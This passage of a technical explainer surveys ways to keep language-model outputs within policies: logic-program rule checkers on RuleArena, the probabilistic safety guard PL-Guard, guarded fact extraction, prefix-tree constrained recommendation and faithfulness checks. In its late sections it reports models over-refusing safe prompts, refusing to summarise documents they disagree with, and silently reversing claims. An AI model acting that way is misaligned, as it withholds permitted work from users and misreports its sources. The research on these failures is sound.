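4. Clingo, an answer set solver, combines these facts with the program and works out the permitted outcomes.
5. Ordinary code converts the outcome into a fee, a tax bill or a verdict.

The team tested the system on RuleArena, a set of 816 problems that other researchers published in 2025. It has 300 problems on airline fees, 300 on American income tax and 216 on whether NBA transactions break the league's salary rules. The team added 300 workplace situations that a model must classify as safe or unsafe under a conduct policy. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For comparison, the same models answered directly, with the whole policy in the prompt. The team tried this both with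 and without a worked example, except on workplace conduct, where it gave none.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the model's best accuracy from prompting, and the second is its accuracy with Policy-as-Logic:

| Model that answers or extracts facts | Airline fees | Income tax | Basketball | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.38 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
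| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.07 → 0.94 | 0.07 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 → 0.97 | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.93 |

The results in the airline column test only the second premise. With GPT-OSS supplying the facts, the program gave the right total for all 300 queries. The rules were therefore good enough for this test, and the other models' errors must come from misreading the queries. Granite, the smallest model, recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US domestic flight, so Clingo calculated $2,249 instead of $2,314. Granite made the same mistake with flights involving Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya.

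Even a low error rate per fact adds up. If a fee depends on ten facts and a model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in only about 82% of queries (0.98¹⁰).

Writing a policy as logic can also expose a question that the policy leaves open. For 94 of the airline queries, the solver found two or three possible answers, because a passenger had several bags of different weights and the rules allowed more than one choice of free bag. Nair and colleagues set the solver to choose the cheapest assignment, which matches the benchmark's reference answers. An airline adopting such a program should decide for itself whether it wants the same rule.

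### How strong the comparison is

The gains over prompting are large on airline fees, but the four models are well behind those of late 2026. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that could search files and run code. The best of them scored about 86% on tax problems without a rule program prepared in advance. The problems differ from RuleArena's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a prompting baseline of 0.10 is out of date. Scores in other fields were much lower. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model overall, averaged 55.3% across six fields, and only 60.4% when it was given the correct rules instead of having to find them.

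On basketball problems from RuleArena, a newer model without a solver scored close to Policy-as-Logic, which uses one. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 with an improved method for finding the relevant rules answered 44.2% of 156 problems correctly. Policy-as-Logic scored between 0.36 and 0.50 on its set of 216 problems.

Nair and colleagues also compare their system with having a model write a new program for each query. They cite a top airline score of 0.40 for that approach on the DeonticBench benchmark, but that figure comes from a subset of especially hard cases, and the models were given no examples. In the same results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.91 on those cases after seeing worked examples, so the approach can evidently work on airline fees too.

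To test stability, the team had a model reword every query in six ways: longer, paraphrased, with distracting details, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone and in a frustrated tone. On airline fees, Policy-as-Logic scored 0.98 with GPT-OSS, 0.93 with Qwen, 0.94 with Llama and 0.62 with Granite, all close to the original results. Prompting scored at most 0.27. Rewording made little difference to either method on basketball, where Policy-as-Logic scored from 0.37 to 0.48 and prompting scored at most 0.39.

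On the reworded tax queries, Policy-as-Logic scored from 0.24 to 0.29, while every model scored 0.00 with prompting. The zero is surprising for GPT-OSS, which had answered a tenth of the original tax questions correctly but got essentially none of up to 1,800 reworded versions right. Perhaps the rewording damaged some of the long lists of figures in the tax questions, which would make the prompting baseline look more fragile than it is.

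The system also uses fewer tokens, because the model doesn't have to reread the policy for each query. An airline query takes 1,175 tokens instead of 11,684, and a basketball query takes 2,879 instead of 21,846. The saving is smaller for a tax query, which takes 4,143 tokens instead of 9,816. The workplace policy is so short that the schema adds more tokens than it saves, and a query takes 975 tokens instead of 502.

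### The same tax score from four models

All four models scored 0.31 on income tax, although the largest is fifteen times the size of the smallest. Each scored 0.58 on the easiest returns, 0.28 on the middle group and 0.07 on the hardest. If misreading were the main problem, Granite should have done worse than the others, as it did on airline fees. The most likely explanation is something the models shared, especially the rule program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

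If that program lacks a tax credit, for example, every return that depends on the credit comes out wrong, whichever model reads it. Harder returns involve more rules, so they are more likely to need one that is missing, which fits the fall from 0.58 to 0.07. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have known gaps, but they don't identify the domains or count the errors the gaps cause.

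The one tax misreading they published fits this explanation. Granite misread gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final tax by $1,956. The return belonged to the hardest group, where the program gave the right answer about 7% of the time. A misreading there would seldom lower the score, because the answer would usually have been wrong anyway.

The schema and the code that converts the results are shared too, and either could have lost information or rounded an amount differently. The reference answers are another possible cause. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that RuleArena's own tax program leaves out a rule on the tax form, which tells the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the program keeps the negative result of 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and calculates a refund of $387.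 With the rule restored, the taxpayer owes $703.

Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, or 9%. Even if Policy-as-Logic had calculated all 27 correctly and lost credit for each, the correction would raise its score to 0.40 at most, so this error can't explain most of the shortfall. Xiao and Cai don't claim that the error affected the Policy-as-Logic results. The same reference program also treats a missing input from another tax schedule as zero, which applies the closed-world assumption to a number.

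To separate the causes, one could enter the correct facts by hand, run Clingo and count the answers that are still wrong. The same test would also be useful for basketball, where Nair and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of extracting facts about several transactions at once. But GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama all scored exactly 0.41 on the hardest group, so gaps in the program they share may also limit the results.

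### How well models write logic programs

In Policy-as-Logic, one faulty program affects hundreds of answers, so it matters how often models write such programs correctly. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program for that case, which a solver runs.

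The team tested eight models from 2025 on hard subsets of 28 to 80 cases. The table gives the best score that any model achieved with each method:

| Task | Direct answer | Prolog program |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a tax bill | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Calculate airline fees | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Judge a claim about tax | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer a question on housing law | 32.1 | 46.8 |

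The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others show macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Each model had two attempts at the program method, one with worked examples and one without, so the right-hand column has a slight advantage. The margins of error are wide, often more than 15 points either way on the smaller subsets, so only the airline difference is clear.

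The causes of failure vary with the field. Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than nine in ten faulty programs applied the wrong rule. On tax calculations, the most common fault was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. On airline fees, once the models were given worked examples, every remaining failure involved arithmetic or a numerical threshold. A solver does arithmetic correctly, but the answer will still be wrong if the program specifies the wrong calculation.

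*DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 programming tasks in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. The tasks come from fields such as software analysis, and the team wrote the questions to have a single intended answer, so the tasks measure skill in writing logic more than in interpreting policies. The best result from prompting was 75.7%, by Claude Opus 5 with one example of input and output.

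Coding agents did better. They could run a program, see the error messages and revise it:

| Outcome over the 136 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | As an agent | Claude Opus 5 alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% | 83.1% | 64.2% | 86.8% |
| Programs that would not compile | 35.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| Programs that compiled but were not correct | 28.7 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 17.0 |

The last two rows give the average number of programs per run. Running the code eliminated almost all the programs that the software rejected, but most of those that ran and gave wrong results remained. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the strongest models no longer write answer set programs that fail to parse, and it counts programs with wrong answers separately.

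Most of the agents' remaining errors involved recursion, in which a rule refers to itself. Policies contain recursion too. To find everything that a course ultimately requires, a program needs the prerequisites, their prerequisites and so on:

```prolog
requires(A, C) :- prerequisite(A, C).
requires(A, C) :- prerequisite(A, B), requires(B, C).
```

Without the second line, the program finds only the first layer. It still runs and gives the right answer for any course with a short chain.

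### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Li and colleagues gave each agent one example to test its program against. Programs that matched the example exactly still failed on new data about one time in eight. A developer who tests a refund policy on only one case runs the same risk, even if the refund is right.

A correct answer can come from wrong rules. Dou and colleagues released a reference program for each of their tasks, keeping only programs whose final answers matched the known ones. Xiao and Cai examined some of these programs. In one tax case, Alice should receive an exemption of $2,000 for herself and another $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out. The total is still $4,000, so the program passed, but it would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants.

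Human readers also miss such errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model from January 2024 translated four statements into code. The people running the exercise accepted three wrong translations as correct and discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. Current models translate better, but the example shows that a wrong rule can look plausible.

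Tests reveal more errors if they compare intermediate results as well as the final answer. A test that listed the people for whom Alice may claim an exemption would have found both errors. Testers also need cases on each side of every limit, such as bags of 23 kg and 24 kg, and at least one case for every exception.

A reviewer can also check the program for missing requirements and for rules that the policy doesn't support. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a passage that justifies it. In the approach that Handschuh and colleagues call Model as Author, a model drafts the rules, software checks them and a person decides whether to adopt them. Amazon's commercial checker combines translations by several models with human review, and some agent developers check their specifications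 by hand.

### What a policy leaves to judgement

Better translation doesn't settle what counts as a reasonable cause for waiving Mei's fee. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, give an idea of how much of a policy can avoid terms like "reasonable cause". They built a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 policies and wrote fixed code to check 16 of them. The code inspects the assistant's replies, its requests to the booking software and the database. It can check, for instance, whether a price is in dollars, whether a booking exceeds the passenger limit and whether a connection leaves enough time.

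The team first used a language model to judge compliance with the other four policies, which required the assistant to mention premium options, suggest a return flight when appropriate, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing private. Two members of the team labelled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly, so the questions evidently had clear answers, at least to people who knew the policies well. But the model matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases.

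Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with fixed code for these four too, but warned that the code may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, a program that looks for the word "confirm" could miss a customer who writes "go ahead". Four-fifths of this policy was straightforward to encode, and the rest needed either an unreliable judge or crude code. The proportion could be quite different for a real airline, because the team designed these policies for an environment where software could check them.

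On the workplace rules in Policy-as-Logic, nearly all of which need judgement, prompting alone scored 0.95 or 0.96, and adding the solver brought no consistent gain. A typical rule forbids working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Its logical form only labels a text "unsafe" if the text describes such conduct, so the model that extracts this fact has already made the decision. Granite misclassified a reminder that using vape pens before meetings breaks company policy, apparently because the message mentioned vaping, even though it was forbidding it.

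An airline could reduce its reliance on judgement by listing causes that always qualify, such as medical equipment, and referring all other requests to staff. The solver can apply such a list consistently. But because the airline has made part of the judgement in advance, it will sometimes get results it doesn't want, such as when a passenger avoids the fee by labelling an ordinary bag "medical".

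### Passing uncertainty to the solver

Policy-as-Logic turns each extracted fact into a plain statement, however unsure the model was. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check on a chatbot's replies that keeps this uncertainty. It uses ProbLog, a form of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities.

For each fact in the policy, such as "the response refuses the request", a model has to answer True or False. The software reads the probabilities *q*(True) and *q*(False) that the model assigns to these two tokens, and calculates

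*p* = *q*(True) ÷ (*q*(True) + *q*(False)).

One test prompt asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refused to answer. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the request was harmless. A ProbLog rule classifies refusing a harmless request as excessive. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a probability of 0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54 that the refusal was excessive. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer.

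Multiplying probabilities makes the solver less likely to accept conclusions that depend on several doubtful facts. If two facts each have a probability of 0.6, a system that rounds them treats both as true and applies the rule. ProbLog multiplies them to get 0.36 and doesn't apply the rule. In Mei's case, a system could ask her to confirm the weight of her bag when the probability is intermediate.

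Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3. Another model judged the replies:

| Method | Unsafe prompts with a harmful answer | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard allowed 11 fewer harmful answers than the model judge but blocked or limited 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. The team didn't compare PL-Guard with a version that rounded each fact's probability to true or false, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed.

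A more detailed policy helped somewhat. With 4 facts to check, PL-Guard gave harmful answers to 2.0% of the unsafe prompts. With 16 facts, the share fell to the 0.5% in the table, and using 24 brought no further improvement.

The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that statements given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Chatterji and colleagues had not calibrated theirs. In one test, a user wanted another person's official record, and the model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.06. ProbLog combined this with a probability of 0.107 that the reply gave harmful instructions, got about 0.006, and allowed the reply. The evaluator counted that as a failure, although Chatterji and colleagues note that directing the user to the proper government office was arguably safe. ProbLog's arithmetic was correct, but it cannot detect when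 a model is confidently wrong about a fact.

### Asking only the questions that make sense

Other extraction errors arise because the software asks for facts that a text doesn't contain. If it asks for the weight of a passenger's second bag, a model may give a number even though the passenger has only one bag. *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* (Alviano, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to prevent such questions. Each type of fact has guards, conditions that must hold before the software asks for it. A guard for the second bag's weight would be that the passenger has a second bag.

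The software goes through the types of fact in a fixed order. Let *D*ᵢ₋₁ be the facts known before step *i*, and *E*ᵢ the facts that the model would extract at that step. If every guard for the step holds, the new set of facts is

*D*ᵢ = Solve(*D*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ *E*ᵢ),

where Solve adds whatever follows from the rules for that step. If any guard fails, the software doesn't call the model, and *D*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ₋₁. Conclusions from one step can therefore determine which questions come next.

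Alviano and colleagues tried this on descriptions of four kinds of logic puzzle. The first question identified the puzzle, and the guards then excluded questions about the other three. With Llama 3.1 70B, the number of calls to the model fell by 72%, from 3,072 to 864, and the F1 score for the extracted facts rose from 0.572 to 0.963. But asking every question and deleting the inadmissible answers afterwards also scored 0.963, so the guards' only advantage over filtering afterwards was the smaller number of calls.

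One wrong fact can change a solver's answer, and a model that scores well on individual facts can still make an error in many descriptions. The 70B model extracted every fact correctly in only 46.9% of the puzzles, and an 8B version did so in 2.3%, despite an F1 of 0.842.

The guards do not check the model's answers to admissible questions. Because Mei has a bag, the software can query the model for its weight, but the model may misread 50 pounds as 50 kg. An early mistake can also prevent later questions. If the model misses a second bag, the guard's condition is not met, so the software skips the question about that bag's weight and the airline undercharges.

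As a complementary check, FrameX can require the model to quote the passage that supports each fact, then test whether the quotation appears in the source and contains the extracted value. This would catch Granite's misreading of $29,314 as $29,114, because $29,114 does not appear in the query. It could miss another of Granite's errors, in which the model recorded the $30 million salary from a basketball player's new contract as the salary from the old one, which was $16 million. Both figures are in the text, and the check doesn't establish which contract a figure belongs to.

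A quotation also does not help when the schema requires something that the user never wrote. The traveller from Wuhan gave a city, but the airline schema required a region. A safer schema would require the city, and the program would look up the region in a database table, so the model would only have to copy a word. The chatbot could then show the passenger the route, the number of bags and their weights before it quotes a fee.

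## Keeping recommendations inside a catalogue

Omar's college offered him a handful of courses, which fit easily into a prompt, but a toy shop may sell hundreds of thousands of products. If the shop's chatbot is given only a customer's past purchases, it has to rely on its training for product names, and may recommend a toy that doesn't exist or a real one that the shop doesn't sell.

### How often models leave the catalogue

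Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four language models the 30 most recent choices of about 300 people per catalogue and asked for ten recommendations for each person. The models did not see the catalogues. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that fell outside them:

| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys (Amazon) |
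|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0 | 11.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 12.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7 | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 50.6 |

Results probably differ between catalogues because film titles appear often in the training text, while most toy names rarely appear outside shop pages. Ravikumar ran the tests in May 2026, and the stronger models now available may have learned more toy names.

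These rates depend heavily on how the software decides that two names mean the same item. An exact comparison would count *Se7en* as an invention, because MovieLens lists it as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". A common looser rule accepts too much, because it matches any long title that contains all the words of some short catalogue entry. On a sample of toys, that rule counted 93.8% as being in the catalogue, whereas a person checking the same toys found 48.9%. Ravikumar therefore used a language model as the judge, after testing it against 201 human labels. The model misjudged about a fifth of the individual toys, but its false matches and false rejections almost cancelled out, so the overall rate is more reliable than any single judgement.

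Asking the models how sure they were helped little. Their average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every catalogue, and discarding the least confident recommendations never lowered the rate by more than 1.65 percentage points.

### Choosing from a list or matching to a real item

The simplest way to keep recommendations inside a catalogue is to put the permitted items in the prompt, as Aurora does. A list of Amazon's 890,874 toys would be too long for this, at nearly nine million tokens if each name takes ten. A search program has to pick a few dozen candidates first, and the model can't recommend a suitable toy that the search has missed. The model may also recommend items that aren't on the list, as SmartCourse's did. The shop can prevent that by numbering the candidates, having the model reply with a number, and rejecting any number that isn't on the list.

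Another remedy lets the model write freely and then finds the closest real item. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems*, call their version BIGRec. They first train a model on people's viewing histories until it writes plausible film titles. Some of these films don't exist, such as their example "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)", which might well suit a viewer from Sichuan. BIGRec then converts the title into a vector *o*, compares it with the vector *e*ᵢ of each real film, and ranks the films by distance:

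*D*ᵢ = ‖*e*ᵢ − *o*‖.

The film with the smallest *D*ᵢ is ranked first. BIGRec can also shorten the distances of popular films, which biases the ranking towards them.

Matching a model's suggestion to the nearest film in the catalogue always returns something, even if the catalogue contains nothing like the film the model described. A service can set a maximum distance and tell users when no film falls within it. It should also write any explanation after the matching, because reasons for watching an invented film may not apply to its replacement.

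### Blocking tokens with a prefix tree

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid title in the first place. Suppose a streaming service has four films, *Iron Sky*, *Iron Monkey*, *Spirited* and *Spirited Away*, and treat each word as one token. The software stores the titles in a prefix tree, in which titles that begin alike share a branch:

```
start
├── Iron
│   ├── Sky ── end
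│   └── Monkey ── end
└── Spirited
    ├── end
    └── Away ── end
```

When the model is about to name a film, the software looks up the branches at the start of the tree. It sets the probability of every token except "Iron" and "Spirited" to zero and rescales those two probabilities to add up to 1. If the model picks "Iron", the software moves down that branch and allows only "Sky" or "Monkey", so the model can't write "Iron Man". After "Spirited", the model may end the title or continue with "Away". Once the title is complete, the software lifts the restriction and the model continues its sentence.

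*Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on three catalogues. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of recommendations outside the catalogue. The second is the hit rate, or how often the ten recommendations included the item the person chose next.

| Method | Steam games | Films and TV | Toys |
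|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 16.1 / 3.8 | 61.2 / 0.5 | 89.6 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B trained to recommend, writing freely | 1.8 / 7.3 | 17.5 / 13.3 | 35.9 / 4.0 |
| BIGRec | 0 / 4.0 | 0 / 8.6 | 0 / 4.1 |
| The same trained Llama with a prefix tree | 0 / 7.5 | 0 / 14.0 | 0 / 5.8 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether they use the prefix tree, which raised the hit rate on toys by almost half. Without it, over a third of the toys the model recommended were outside the catalogue and about a third were repeats, so many places on each list were wasted. BIGRec was trained differently, so its lower scores may not be due to matching. Liao and colleagues' own matching method scored 6.0 on toys, close to the prefix tree's score, but only 6.0 on games and 11.5 on films.

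GPT-4o recommended films outside the catalogue 61% of the time, while none of Ravikumar's models exceeded 2.7%. The models, catalogues and matching rules all differed, so a shop can't assume that a published rate for films applies to its own catalogue.

### How blocking changes the choice

Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which valid item the model recommends. Suppose the model gives "Iron" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Spirited" 0.1. After "Iron", 99% of the probability goes to titles that the service doesn't have, chiefly *Iron Man*, while "Sky" gets 0.006 and "Monkey" 0.004. After "Spirited", both possible continuations are permitted, and "Away" gets 0.7 and ending the title 0.3. Before blocking, *Spirited Away* is the most probable valid title, at 0.07 against 0.0054 for *Iron Sky*, but blocking the invalid tokens after "Iron" raises *Iron Sky* to 0.54.

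| Film | Model's own probability | Share among the four films | Probability with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iron Sky* | 0.9 × 0.006 = 0.0054 | 5% | 54% |
| *Iron Monkey* | 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036 | 3% | 36% |
| *Spirited Away* | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 64% | 7% |
| *Spirited* | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 28% | 3% |

Among the films on offer, the model gives the two *Spirited* titles a combined share of 92%. With blocking, however, it names an *Iron* film 90% of the time. When the model would have suggested *Iron Man*, the viewer will probably get *Iron Sky*, a comedy about Nazis on the moon, instead.

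The error comes from rescaling. If *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t*, blocking gives a title *x* the probability

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ),

where *p*(*x*) is the model's own probability. For the *Iron* films, *Z*₂ is 0.01, so rescaling multiplies their probabilities by 100. For the *Spirited* films, every *Z*ₜ is 1 and nothing changes. The software permits "Iron" because at least one film begins that way, without considering how little of the probability after "Iron" belongs to such films.

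Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that this distortion can be large when the model gives much of its probability to forbidden outputs. Their theorem shows only that some model and some catalogue produce the bias, although they call it universal. The distortion depends on how unevenly the forbidden titles are spread among the branches. If forbidden titles took half the probability after "Iron" and half after "Spirited", rescaling would double the probability of every allowed film and leave the films' relative shares unchanged.

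Their correction, DISC, draws a title using the tree, multiplies the *Z*ₜ along the way, and accepts the title with a probability equal to their product. It would always accept a *Spirited* film but accept an *Iron* film only 1% of the time, which restores the 92%. In this example it would need about nine draws on average. In practice, DISC stops after a few rejections, draws a second batch, and picks from it using the same products as weights. Ye and colleagues tested it on finding Wikipedia entries. With models trained for the task, allowing four draws instead of one raised the average document-retrieval score from 0.616 to 0.640. With an untrained model on another task, the relevance score rose from 0.640 to 0.735, but the run took almost four times as long.

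*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) derives a correction that avoids repeated draws. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model will produce valid output after that token, which is 0.01 for "Iron" and 1 for "Spirited". Calculating the exact chance takes a lot of computation, so a small additional model estimates it.

### Distortions measured in recommender systems

Most recommenders of this kind use beam search rather than drawing titles at random. Beam search extends many partial titles in parallel and keeps the best few at each step. If the software blocks tokens without rescaling the rest, each title keeps the model's own score. The search would then correctly rank *Spirited Away* first if it could keep both "Iron" and "Spirited", but if it could keep only one partial title, it would drop "Spirited" at the first step and never recover it. *Spend Search Where It Pays*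 (2026) identifies this irreversible pruning as a weakness of beam search in recommendation, because a low-probability branch can contain the item the user would value most.

The practical effect of rescaling depends on the model's training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*, a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities, compared beam search with and without rescaling on MovieLens. The recommended films overlapped by 99.9% on average, and accuracy was nearly identical. The model had learned to give nearly all its early probability to valid tokens, so the *Z*ₜ that matter most were close to 1. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) likewise reports that 99% to 100% of a trained recommender's outputs corresponded to real items.

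That is reassuring for a model whose only constraint is the catalogue it learned. It may not hold for a chatbot that wasn't trained on the catalogue, or when a shop adds a rule the model has never encountered, such as excluding out-of-stock items. In those cases, the model may give most of its probability to forbidden items.

Beam search can also distort the ranking when it adjusts scores for length. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, point out that software often divides a title's score by its length, because long titles otherwise score lower for having more probabilities to multiply. Suppose two titles have the same total log-probability of −3, but one has three tokens and the other has six, three of which were certain to follow. Dividing by length gives −1 and −0.5, so the longer title ranks higher although the model considered the two equally likely. A prefix tree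 with rescaling makes such cases more common, because it gives a probability of exactly 1 to any token that is the only one permitted.

Bao and colleagues also found that the lists contained too many near-duplicates, such as PlayStation 3 and PlayStation 4. Their correction drops the division by length and mixes in scores from a second recommender, which learns from purchase patterns without using the titles. On a catalogue of CDs, this raised the hit rate for ten recommendations from 9.6% to 10.9%. Liao and colleagues instead train the model to choose only among the permitted tokens. This improved results slightly on films and toys but not on games.

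### Fresh videos on YouTube

YouTube uses constrained decoding at a much larger scale. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, describe one use in which a model may recommend only videos from the past seven days. This rule leaves about 20 million videos from a collection of between 100 million and 1 billion. The model, based on Google's Gemini, has 3 billion parameters. It identifies each video by a code of eight tokens instead of a title, and similar videos have codes that begin alike.

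A conventional prefix tree would have been too slow, because the specialised chips that run the model would have had to wait at every step while an ordinary processor searched the tree. That added 31.3 milliseconds per step, more than twice the model's own running time. Su and colleagues flattened the tree into tables that the chips can read directly, which cut the delay to 0.033 milliseconds, or 0.25% of the running time. The tables take up at most about 1.5 gigabytes. The software blocks tokens without rescaling the others, which avoids the first distortion, and keeps 70 partial codes at each step, which reduces the risk of the second.

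In a live experiment, the team added this model as an extra source of suggestions for a feed of short videos. Every video it suggested met the seven-day rule. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%, and the click-through rate rose by 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.29%. The increase in views of new videos is unsurprising, since the added source suggests only those. The small rise in click-through rate is better evidence that people liked the suggestions, but it reflects the effect of the whole new source, not just the blocking.

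The tree can also steer a model towards items absent from its training data. Su and colleagues held back the newest 2% of Amazon beauty products and tested whether a model could predict which of them people would choose. The model's first suggestion was never right without a constraint, but it was right 4.3% of the time when the tree contained only the new products, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

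### What the tree guarantees

If the software builds the tree only from catalogue entries that satisfy a given rule, every item the model names through the tree satisfied that rule when the tree was built. The rule can be anything a program can check one item at a time, such as whether the item is in stock or has an age rating of 12 or below. If the rule depends on the customer, the software needs a tree of the items permitted for that customer.

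The guarantee covers only names the model generates using the tree. In most designs, the model turns the blocking on by writing a special marker, and it can write anything before the marker and after the title. When Liao and colleagues instructed Llama to use the marker without training it to do so, between 2.6% and 11.9% of its recommendations were still outside the catalogue, apparently because it sometimes named items without writing the marker first. Training the model to use the marker brought the rate to zero. Even then, the model can describe a real product falsely.

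The tree can also be out of date. YouTube builds its tables in advance, and Su and colleagues leave live stock changes to future work. If a toy sells out after the shop builds its tree, the model can still recommend it. The shop should therefore check its stock records again just before showing the reply.

A valid item can still be a poor recommendation. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) notes that the tree does not ensure relevance, diversity or fairness, and treats repeats and the number of items as things to measure. Rules about combinations of items, such as Omar's credit limit, still require a check on the whole list. *Controllable Generative Recommendation via Guided Token Refinement* (2026) uses a tree to find valid items, then separately ranks them against the requirements for the list. Ranking only makes lists that meet the requirements more likely, so it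 can't enforce a strict limit.

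## Checking the text after it is written

A prefix tree can ensure that an adviser names a real course, but the model still writes the rest of the sentence freely. Aurora's fourth premise is that the text contains only claims the validator checked, and a model can violate this premise even when every fact in its prompt is correct. Suppose the adviser receives one approved record for Omar: Databases, 3 credits, taught in spring, requires Programming 1. The table lists ways to misstate this record and the share of texts in a recent experiment that contained each kind of error.

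| Error | What the adviser might write | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added fact | Databases has no final exam. | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Missing fact | (Leaves out the prerequisite.) | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Reversed relation | Programming 1 requires Databases. | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Wrong relation | Databases replaces Programming 1. | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Wrong name or value | Databases requires Statistics. | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

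The rates come from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They gave nine open models sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events, and had them turn each set into sentences in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, labelled the errors. The rates varied within each range depending on whether the writing model took the facts to be true, fictional or false. Aurora's 7-billion-parameter model would fall in a middle group, which added facts in 1.3% to 2.4% of texts. Faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts grew, which favours short prompts like Aurora's.

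Some of the facts were deliberately false, to test whether models replace the facts they are given with what they learned in training. When the record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. An adviser could make the same mistake with a course that used to carry 4 credits and now carries 3. But such replacements were rare, and false facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

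### When a model disagrees with its source

The effect is much larger when a source contradicts a model's strong views. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents and asked models to summarise them. The documents in each pair differed only in one claim, which models would agree with in one version and reject in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents it agreed with but only 66.7% of those it disagreed with.

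Many of these failures are easy to notice. When Claude failed on safety-related topics, it usually refused to write a summary. It reversed the claim without warning in 1.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a version of Tulu 3, an open model. Most of the gap appeared during the training stage that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer.

A course catalogue is unlikely to conflict with what a model learned in training, but a hospital's records might. For example, a specialist unit might permit a higher dose than the model learned was safe. If the model writes the usual dose instead, the reply will look responsible but contradict the approved record.

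### Additions that model judges miss

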